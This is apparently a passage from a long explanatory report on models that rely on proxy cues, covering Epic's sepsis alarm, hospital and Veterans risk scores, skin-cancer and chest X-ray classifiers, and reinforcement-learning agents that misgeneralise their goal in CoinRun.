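This was clearly a distribution shift, but it is weak evidence about the proxy cue. Covid-19 can cause fever and organ damage, which should raise a sepsis model's scores, and it may also have led doctors to order more antibiotics and tests. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and could not separate these causes. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without Covid-19, despite the large difference in alerts. That fits a general rise in scores better than a cue that no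 longer predicted sepsis. The pause was still sensible, because too many alerts can overwhelm nurses even when the model ranks patients well.

### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each hospital can train it on its own patients. Its labels come from Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and a suspected infection. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

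Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. They again applied a time cut, this time at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which they took as the sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before clinicians acted |
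| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These drops are far smaller than the first version's. The new model flagged the cases it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. It also outperformed the first version on the same patients at all four systems.

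The change at Michigan from 0.47 to 0.80 partly reflects differences between the studies. The newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easy to tell from septic patients. Half of its Michigan patients without sepsis left within 17 hours, so they had far fewer chances to reach a high score than the patients in the 2024 study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of patients matters. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

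Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so its alerts could not prompt the orders they were supposed to precede. Ending the evaluation at the first lactate order lowered the model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, while ending it at blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower it. The drop again looks like dependence on the doctors. But the lactate cutoff also raised another measure of accuracy, which increases when sepsis is more common among the patients compared. The cutoff may have left a sicker group in which sepsis is harder to detect.

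The second version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' most obvious orders, though its inputs still include patients' drugs and procedures. This kind of audit could miss subtler traces of suspicion, such as the hour at which someone requests a routine test. False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged in the four-system study had sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

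### The shortage of blood-culture bottles

In the summer of 2024, hospitals ran short of blood culture bottles made by Becton Dickinson. About half of US laboratories use the company's blood culture system, which accepts only its own bottles. In an alert on 23 July, *Disruptions in Availability of Becton Dickinson (BD) BACTEC™ Blood Culture Bottles* (2024), the CDC told hospitals to cut unnecessary cultures.

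Butt, Kressel and Haines (2024), in *Rapid Implementation of a Clinical Decision-support Workflow*, describe a hospital that cut its weekly use of blood culture bottles by nearly 30% by building restrictions into its electronic records. *Lessons learned from a diagnostic stewardship intervention* (Cohen Yatziv, Mena Lora and colleagues, 2025) reports that orders at the University of Illinois Hospital fell by 60%, from 636 a week to 259. Nurses there had been ordering cultures automatically after events such as a sepsis alert, and the hospital ended the practice. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital hardly changed, at 18.7% before and 18.8% after.

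For any alarm that follows culture orders, this is a clear case of other people changing the cue. Administrators and doctors did so to save bottles and did not intend to affect the alarm. Ending automatic orders also broke a possible loop in which an alert leads to an order, which raises the next score.

The shortage also affected patients who did have sepsis. Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2025), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, reviewed sepsis cases at two Nebraska hospitals that had to meet a federal rule requiring prompt cultures. Before the shortage, 5 of 628 reviewed cases broke the rule because the patient had no blood culture within a day of starting antibiotics, compared with 11 of 112 during the shortage. Most of these patients came to no apparent harm, often because a urine culture had already identified the infection.

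No published study appears to have measured how the Epic alarm behaved during the shortage, so we can only infer the effects from how it works. If culture orders raise the score, either directly or because they come with other orders that do, then a septic patient without a culture order should get a lower score and a later alert, or none. Fewer culture orders should also mean fewer false alarms. AUROC could rise or fall. If doctors dropped only the least useful cultures, the remaining orders would indicate sepsis more reliably, and a model that relied on them might improve.

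Dutta and colleagues' study of the second version ran from March to the end of August 2024 and found no drift in weekly accuracy. That is mildly reassuring, but the study covers only the first weeks of the shortage, and this version depended little on cultures. The labels are also a problem, because Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, counts an infection only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient who got no culture of any kind would not be counted as a case, so a missed alert for that patient would not count as a miss.

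The shortage offers a natural experiment because hospitals that used another company's bottles had less reason to cut back on cultures. Researchers could compare stored scores from these hospitals and the affected ones before and after July 2024. They would need labels that don't depend on orders, such as doctors' later review of the charts. The first version would be the one to test, since its scores were much less accurate when Kamran and colleagues excluded the period after cultures.

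### Whether the alarm has helped patients

An alarm that follows suspicion could still help, because doctors often order tests before they order treatment, and an alert in between might bring the antibiotics forward. This may explain some of the favourable results for the first version. In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings, a result that Epic (2021) publicised. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing alerts, but Dutta and colleagues warn that it relied on billing codes and may have been counting milder cases by the end. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

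Reviews are also mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various kinds of alert system and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. A 2026 review of Epic's prediction tools put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection to applying that figure to the second version.

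*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. It compared patients at one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. Mortality was 1.21%, against the 1.82% that the study's statistical model predicted without the alarm, and antibiotic use was 43.5% instead of 47.0%. But the period with the alarm ran from 21 August to 26 December 2024, during the bottle shortage. If this health system was also restricting cultures, that alone could have reduced both recorded sepsis and antibiotic use. Patient encounters in the study also fell from about 195 a day to 111, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical model did not capture.

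## Hospital risk scores after the records changed

Other models besides the Epic Sepsis Model depend on what doctors do. A hospital record shows when staff tested a patient and what they found, and both can help predict the patient's future. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the results of tests predicted survival.

The researchers used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in 2005–06 and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they based the prediction on the patient's age, sex and race, plus either the test's result or its timing. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and, if the patient had had the test before, the time between the two tests.

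Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even if their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever its result.

Either the result or the timing improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing was more accurate than the result for 118 of them (68%). The best model for most tests still used both. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple. A real risk score, which also uses a patient's diagnoses and drugs, might gain less from timing.

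A hospital can easily change the timing of tests for administrative reasons. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) explains that staff collect routine samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three to four hours later. Moving the rounds to the afternoon would shift many tests to later in the day, even though the patients' health had not changed.

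### A new code for heart rate

Replacing the software can change records more abruptly. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record software in its intensive care units. The old software stored heart rate as item 211, and the new software stored it as item 220045. A nurse would still see a heart rate on the screen, but a model trained on the old records would receive no data for item 211 and could not use item 220045.

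Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on stored data. Researchers often train models on this hospital's records, but they usually mix all the years because the public version hides the dates to protect patients. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay. They used 21,877 stays from 2001 to 2012 to train and test models that predicted from the first 24 hours whether a patient would die in intensive care. In their main comparison, they retrained the models for each test year on all the earlier years, so the models tested on 2008 had seen only the old codes.

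The AUROC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Three other kinds of model lost between 0.13 and 0.22. Most of the models were slow to recover even when they were retrained on data that included records from the new software, perhaps because the old records still far outnumbered the new ones.

Grouping the items by clinical meaning worked much better. Experts sorted the 181 items into 68 groups and converted the values to common units, so both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The random forest's largest loss was then 0.06, and the other models lost between 0.01 and 0.13. On a second task, predicting stays of more than three days, grouping cut the random forest's loss from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatically matching the items' names to a medical dictionary helped some models but not the random forest.

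Other people's changes caused this failure, but it is weak evidence that the models depended on a proxy cue, because the switch also cut them off from the patients' real heart rates. Grouping does not remove such a dependence. The models' inputs included whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour and how long ago they had last taken it, and grouping carries this information about staff behaviour over to the new software along with the measurements. A grouped model could still go wrong if nurses changed how often they took readings. In 2004, four years before the switch, staff began recording one blood-pressure item much more often.

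Models can continue to perform well over time when there is no wholesale change of codes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) used a newer database from the same hospital, trained models on earlier admissions and tested them on the latest. AUROC changed by at most 0.004 over roughly a decade of changing practice. That database starts in 2008, so the comparison probably doesn't include a switch like the one Nestor and colleagues studied.

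In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) ran a model live at Stanford to predict the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. During the study, a software update renamed medications and the laboratory expanded the test. The model's AUROC was 0.77 in live use, compared with 0.76 on older data. The live sample was small, so the true figure could have been as low as 0.66. It is still plausible that performance held up, because the model relied mainly on age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts, which a change in drug names would not affect.

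### The Veterans score

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, calculates a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score every week for more than 5 million patients. The score ranks patients from 0 to 99 by their risk of going into hospital or dying, and staff use it to find those who may need extra care. The model that produces it is a logistic regression, like the first Epic model.

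Many of the inputs describe care rather than health. In *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation*, Bhalla and Fawcett (2023) list the inputs to the one-year versions of the score, including office visits, consent notes and telephone calls of 21 to 30 minutes, counted from billing codes. They warn that giving a patient more resources may help the patient and still raise the score. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* (2023) adds that many veterans with high scores have serious mental illness or frequent admissions but no life-threatening illness.

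Missing test results also affect the 90-day score. For albumin, a blood protein, "no result" is a separate category with its own effect on the score. An unknown pulse goes into the same category as a normal one. If a clinic replaces visits with telephone calls, some patients will eventually have no recent pulse reading, and their scores will be calculated as if their pulse were normal.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested the 90-day version on 27.8 million yearly observations. The developers had trained it on 2016 data and put it into use in January 2019. The researchers used the original weights to recalculate every patient's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had gone into hospital or died by the following March.

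Nineteen input categories shifted noticeably between 2016 and 2020. They covered office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions, days in hospital, two blood tests, vital signs and the priority group the administration assigns to each veteran. Diagnoses and drugs hardly changed. Most of the shifts came between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic disrupted visits and testing.

Performance was steady until 2018 and then declined on some measures. In the first year, 18.3% of the patients in the top tenth of scores went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% in the last year. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false alarms. AUROC and accuracy stayed stable, with accuracy at 89.9% in both the first and the last year.

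The researchers suggest two causes: the shifts in the inputs, and a fall from 3.8% to 3.0% in the share of all patients who went into hospital or died. Their figures strongly support the second. The top tenth contained about 48% of the patients with these outcomes in both years. If that share had not changed at all, the lower rate of outcomes alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 14.4%, which accounts for almost all of the decline. The researchers also retrained the score without the inputs that had shifted, and its performance declined just as much.

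The outside changes to this deployed system's inputs are well documented, but the evidence that they did much damage is weak. The score may have been protected because it ranks patients. If every patient loses two office visits, everyone's raw risk falls but the order stays much the same.

Several possible causes of the decline are still hard to separate. The inputs changed together, since a patient with fewer visits also gets fewer blood tests, and Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether a given input had come to indicate a different level of risk. The outcome also depends on whether patients get care, so fewer admissions could mean that fewer veterans were ill or that ill veterans stayed at home. The pandemic is probably not the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the decline was already present in the scores from December 2019, and the pandemic could have affected only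 the last few weeks of their 90-day period.

The decline affected a measure the administration uses to judge its own care, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. The share itself hardly changed, at 2.9% for 2018 and 2.8% for 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Those visits may still have been worthwhile, but the measure covered a somewhat different group of people.

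### Four systems followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds in that time.

The study tracked calibration as well as AUROC. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. The calibration slope summarises this across all levels of risk. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so high-risk and low-risk patients differ less in their actual risk than the model predicts. The three figures in each cell below are for the test before use, the first six months of use and the period after that.

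| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened within months while AUROC barely changed. Where staff act on a fixed threshold, worse calibration changes how many patients cross it. In the scan system, AUROC fell early too.

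Kopanitsa then found that the decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. In the ward and sepsis systems, the association with missing inputs was eight to ten times as strong as that with patient demographics. The missing or late inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not yet arrived, and forms that staff had not finished.

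That fits the idea that changes in record-keeping damage these systems but doesn't establish it. Missing data grew as calibration worsened, and any two things that change steadily over the same months will be associated. A pooled analysis that allowed for the passage of time gave similar results, but it covered only four systems in one organisation. The study also does not trace the gaps to particular decisions by staff or suppliers. As with the sepsis alarm, part of the decline may simply come from having less data.

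Other hospitals have seen less decline. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC from year to year. But calibration shifted in some cases, and alerts became more frequent at one hospital but not the other.

### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

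The quickest check is to compare a model's inputs now with its inputs in the past, because it doesn't require waiting to see what happens to patients. Kolla and colleagues used the standardised mean difference, which divides the change in an input's average by its typical spread. For an input that is either present or absent, with a share of p₁ before and p₂ after, it is

$$d = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}}$$

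They counted a change of about 0.1 in either direction as large. If the share of patients with a recent albumin result fell from 60% to 55%, d would be −0.10, just large enough to count. With dozens of inputs, some will change this much without causing harm, so it helps to check those with large weights first. Hospitals can also count how many inputs are missing or late, as Kopanitsa did.

Checking outcomes is slower but more conclusive. In the four-system study, staff could confirm a patient's deterioration within one to three days, but a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. The choice of measure also matters, since someone who tracked only the accuracy of the Veterans score would have seen no change. Successful alarms can also distort the statistics, because a patient who gets early treatment and recovers looks like a false alarm. Kopanitsa therefore recommends monitoring inputs for early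 warning and outcomes for confirmation.

Both checks work only after a change has happened. To learn of changes in advance, a hospital can list every input, record who controls it, and require that person to give notice before altering it. Kopanitsa similarly argues that clinical, technical and quality-control staff should share responsibility for a model with its developers. The table uses real inputs from the Veterans score, but the owners and changes are invented.

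| Input | Who might control it | A change that needs notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone calls of 21–30 minutes | Billing office | Merging two billing codes |
| Latest albumin result | Laboratory manager | Dropping albumin from a standard set of tests |
| Consent notes | Records department | Renaming the type of note |
| Pulse and breathing rate | Nursing managers and the software supplier | Moving check-ups to the telephone, or storing readings in a new field |
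| Priority group | Benefits office | Changing the rules for eligibility |

If engineers are told about a change in advance, they can apply it to last month's records, recalculate the scores and count how many patients cross the alert threshold. For the switch in Boston, they would have blanked out item 211 and the other old codes, which would have made the failure obvious before the new software arrived.

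This is difficult because the owners must know that their decisions count as changes, and some of them work for other companies. New software can also affect sites that have not installed it. VA OIG, the inspector general for the Veterans hospitals, found that poor connections between new record software and the old system caused inaccurate warning flags at sites still using the old one. Any learned score that used those flags as an input would have been wrong too, though the flags themselves were not a learned score.

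### A change that leaves the counts alone

Comparing a system's inputs over time can miss a change in what a cue means if the cue stays just as common. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital deteriorate. Doctors order a night-time blood test for 200 of the 1,000, mostly those they are worried about, and a risk score learns to rely on the test to predict deterioration. Then the laboratory moves some routine tests to the night to spread its workload, while urgent tests move to bedside devices that store their results elsewhere. There are still 200 night-time tests per 1,000 patients, but they are no longer related to how ill the patients are.

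| | Patients, before and after | Deteriorated before | Deteriorated after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night-time test | 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| No night-time test | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) |

The share of patients with a night-time test is 20% throughout, so d is zero. The score still gives a 40% risk to the 200 patients with the test and 2.5% to the rest, which adds up to 100 expected cases. Since 100 patients deteriorate, comparing the totals would not reveal the problem either. Yet sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 20%, and AUROC from 0.83 to 0.5.

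Checking the outcomes separately for high-risk and low-risk patients would reveal the problem, once the outcomes were known. Comparing the inputs with each other might reveal it sooner. If patients with a night-time test used to have fast heart rates and no longer do, a night-time test probably doesn't mean what it used to, even though each input looks normal by itself. But the laboratory manager knew about the change beforehand and could have warned the people who run the score with one email.

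## A skin-cancer classifier and the ink marks doctors draw

Photographs are easier to test than hospital records, because a researcher can photograph a patch of skin, change one thing, and photograph it again. Dermatologists at Heidelberg University tested an image classifier already on the European market this way.

The classifier is a neural network that estimates from a magnified photograph how likely a mole is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It had learned from more than 120,000 images and their diagnoses. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. If many of the training photographs were taken after this marking, ink would have appeared more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles, and the network could have learned to use ink as a sign of melanoma.

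### The same moles with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested the classifier on 130 skin lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles). They photographed each lesion without ink and with ink from a surgical marker. Then they cropped the ink out of the marked images by hand and ran the classifier on all three sets.

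| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Harmless moles flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

The paired photographs are strong evidence that ink raised the scores, because the researchers compared each mole with itself, keeping the patient and the diagnosis the same. In an ordinary clinic, doctors mark the moles that worry them, so marked moles would score higher on average even if the classifier ignored ink. Two photographs of a mole always differ a little in angle or lighting, but those differences would push about as many scores below the alert threshold as above it, so they would not add 41 false alarms.

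If ink caused the extra false alarms, removing it should eliminate them. Cropping the ink out of the photographs did reduce false alarms from 58 to 3, but that is well below the 17 for photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have had another effect too. Perhaps the surrounding skin contained other misleading features, or the network did better when the mole filled the frame. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the ink.

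AUROC fell much less than specificity because ink also raised the scores of melanomas, so most of them still ranked above most harmless moles. A clinic that marked every mole could partly compensate by raising the alert threshold. This would not work for a clinic that marked only some moles, because a harmless mole with ink might score higher than a melanoma without it.

### Why ink might raise the score

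Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the training data are proprietary. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) tested whether such an imbalance could produce the effect. They took public images, removed those of harmless moles that had ink, and added many altered copies of the inked melanoma images. A network trained on this collection had an AUROC of 0.990 on Heidelberg's unmarked photographs and 0.902 on the marked ones, so an imbalance is enough to cause the problem. But they adjusted the size of the imbalance to reproduce the original result, so their experiment is little evidence that the product's training data had one.

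They also tried to remove the dependence. In the most successful version, an extra part of the network learns to detect ink, while training adjusts the shared layers to make that detection fail. This raised AUROC on the marked photographs to 0.957, recovering about 60% of the loss. The method requires someone to label the ink in the training images.

Another possibility is that ink looks like melanoma. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ordinary, unmagnified photographs of skin. Ink appeared in 74% of the images of basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, compared with 58% of the melanoma images and 48% of the images of harmless moles. Yet the network seemed to treat ink as evidence of melanoma, and of one kind of harmless growth, rather than of the carcinoma. Pfau and colleagues propose that this is because ink resembles dark pigment, though they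 did not test the idea directly. If the same is true of the product, balancing the training images might not be enough to fix it.

The network depended substantially on ink. When Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with a flat colour, it gave its original diagnosis for 52% of the images.

The total number of images with ink matters less than whether ink appears more often with one diagnosis than another. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found ink in only 621 of the 25,331 images in a widely used public collection, but did not report how many of those showed melanoma. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) deliberately kept marked photographs in their data for *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*. Their network only had to tell invasive melanomas from early ones. Because both kinds need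 surgery, they argued that doctors were unlikely to mark one more than the other, in which case ink would not help the network choose between them.

### Needless surgery and missed cancers

The likely harm from a false alarm is an operation to remove a harmless mole. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 moles, 10 of which are melanomas. At the specificities in the Heidelberg study, the classifier would give about 157 false alarms if none of the moles had ink and about 537 if they all did.

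Clinicians add the ink as part of normal practice and have no reason to think it affects the software. If a clinician has already decided to remove the mole, a false alarm makes little difference. The risk is greater when staff use ink only to show where a mole is. The study counted errors on photographs rather than operations on patients, so it does not show how often ink leads to unnecessary surgery.

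The opposite danger is that a classifier which depends on ink will miss melanomas that have none. This could be worse, because doctors may not have noticed those melanomas yet, and a classifier could help those patients most. Winkler and colleagues found little sign of this problem. The classifier missed one of the 23 melanomas without ink and none with it, a difference too small to mean much. It also caught all 23 after cropping removed the ink. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei describe these photographs as easy to classify, and the classifier might depend more on ink to score a less obvious melanoma above the threshold.

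The clearest evidence that a proxy cue can hide cancers comes from a research model that relied on coloured calibration patches rather than ink marks. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained the model on public images in which 46% of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, had a patch beside them. They then digitally pasted patches into 361 images of cancers, without covering the lesions, and sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same areas with artificial skin changed the scores much less, so the patches caused the drop, not the loss of the skin underneath.

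Nauta and colleagues next painted over the patches in the training images and retrained the network. Pasting patches beside cancers still cut its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers suggest that patches were now unfamiliar to the network and made its output unreliable. So removing a cue from the training data does not ensure that a network will ignore the cue when it appears.

### Later tests of the product

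The product in the ink study was Moleanalyzer-Pro, made by the German company FotoFinder. By 2021 it had been trained on more than 150,000 images, but other marks could still mislead it. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six designs of scale bar to images of 130 lesions, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and with the worst, the classifier flagged every harmless mole. One design also reduced AUROC to 0.520, close to chance, so a clinic could not have corrected for it by changing the threshold.

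Dark corners, which occur when the round lens does not fill the frame, did less damage. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) found that small and medium ones made little difference, while large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%. AUROC did not change, so a higher threshold probably would have helped here. Neither study repeated the ink test, so it is unclear whether the additional training images made the classifier less sensitive to ink.

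The researchers recommended keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for the classifier. This is sensible advice for a single clinic, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei consider it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. Developers of research models still work around these marks. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a ruler that often appears in the upper right of images in one public collection. Attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output, consistently highlighted the ruler, so the developers set that corner of the maps to zero before using them to produce new training images.

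The product performed much worse in Australia than in Heidelberg. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of version 3.4.1.0 at two Queensland clinics on 373 lesions that doctors suspected were melanoma. The product flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%. Its specificity was 53.7% and its AUROC was about 0.61. American and European studies of the same product had reported sensitivities of 82% to 97%.

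The choice of lesions probably explains part of the difference. Expert doctors had found all 373 suspicious enough to biopsy, so the study left out the obviously harmless moles that are easiest to classify. Three-quarters of the melanomas were also still confined to the top layer of the skin. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not suit Australian patients, which would be a distribution shift.

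The researchers did not test the effect of ink, but the stored photographs could still give some indication of it if only some show ink. Because doctors biopsied every lesion, ink would be a weaker sign of suspicion than in an ordinary clinic, so comparing the scores of marked and unmarked harmless lesions would be fairer than usual.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Medical images can also reveal which hospital made them. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-back images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure there could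 be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89, but that whole range is below 0.931.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's images and about 1% of NIH's. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUROC of 0.861. A network could learn something close to this rule, because the source is easy to recognise. A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of their images. One influential feature was the label that distinguishes the patient's left from right.

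To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on its own test images. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, it did better on its own test images but not on the Indiana images.

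These were research models, not products on sale, and the researchers chose to test them on another hospital's images. But if a product had the same dependence, a hospital that bought new side markers would be changing the cue from outside.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a more extreme case, also in research models. Several published Covid-19 detectors had learned from X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in the same way lost half of their performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better, and networks trained on images from a single region of Spain also did poorly elsewhere.

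Developers can look for such differences before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that search a collection of X-rays for particular shortcuts. The networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public Covid-19 collection, but not in three curated by medical professionals. This method can only rule out shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

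Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut if the cue is present there too. The networks in the Covid-19 study could recognise a patient's sex and position in images from either source, so DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images. They used a second kind of network to alter X-rays so that the diagnosis reversed, and the alterations often added or removed side markers. Researchers have since used this method to audit skin classifiers.

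Finally, they swapped the side markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. A marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and one typical of the uninfected group lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The swap left the lungs in each X-ray unchanged, so the networks must have been responding to the markers.

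## Robots and software agents trained with a planted cue

Other people had collected the X-rays in the Covid-19 study, so the researchers had no control over how the networks came to depend on side markers. Researchers can instead plant a cue by building training data in which an irrelevant feature accompanies the right behaviour. They train a system on this data and then break the link between the feature and the behaviour. They know the cause in advance and can vary its strength.

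### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), built to test how well game-playing programs handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles and monsters to collect a coin at the far right. The agent, which is the program that controls the character, learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that adjusts it to earn more reward. It receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

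In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong goal. The coin was the intended signal, and the proxy cue was the direction or place where the agent had always found it.

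The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A trivial program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may simply come from dying less often.

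The agent that ran to the end might have learned either to keep moving right or to find the wall that stood beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to keep moving right.

The agent also had a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the part that chose actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore come to depend on different cues, and an engineer who looked only at the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

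### How many moved coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and they did so even less as the share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and also trained agents with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level. These agents then found coins placed anywhere in the level.

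In other games, fixing the problem took more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a small area around the corner during training helped only a little, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

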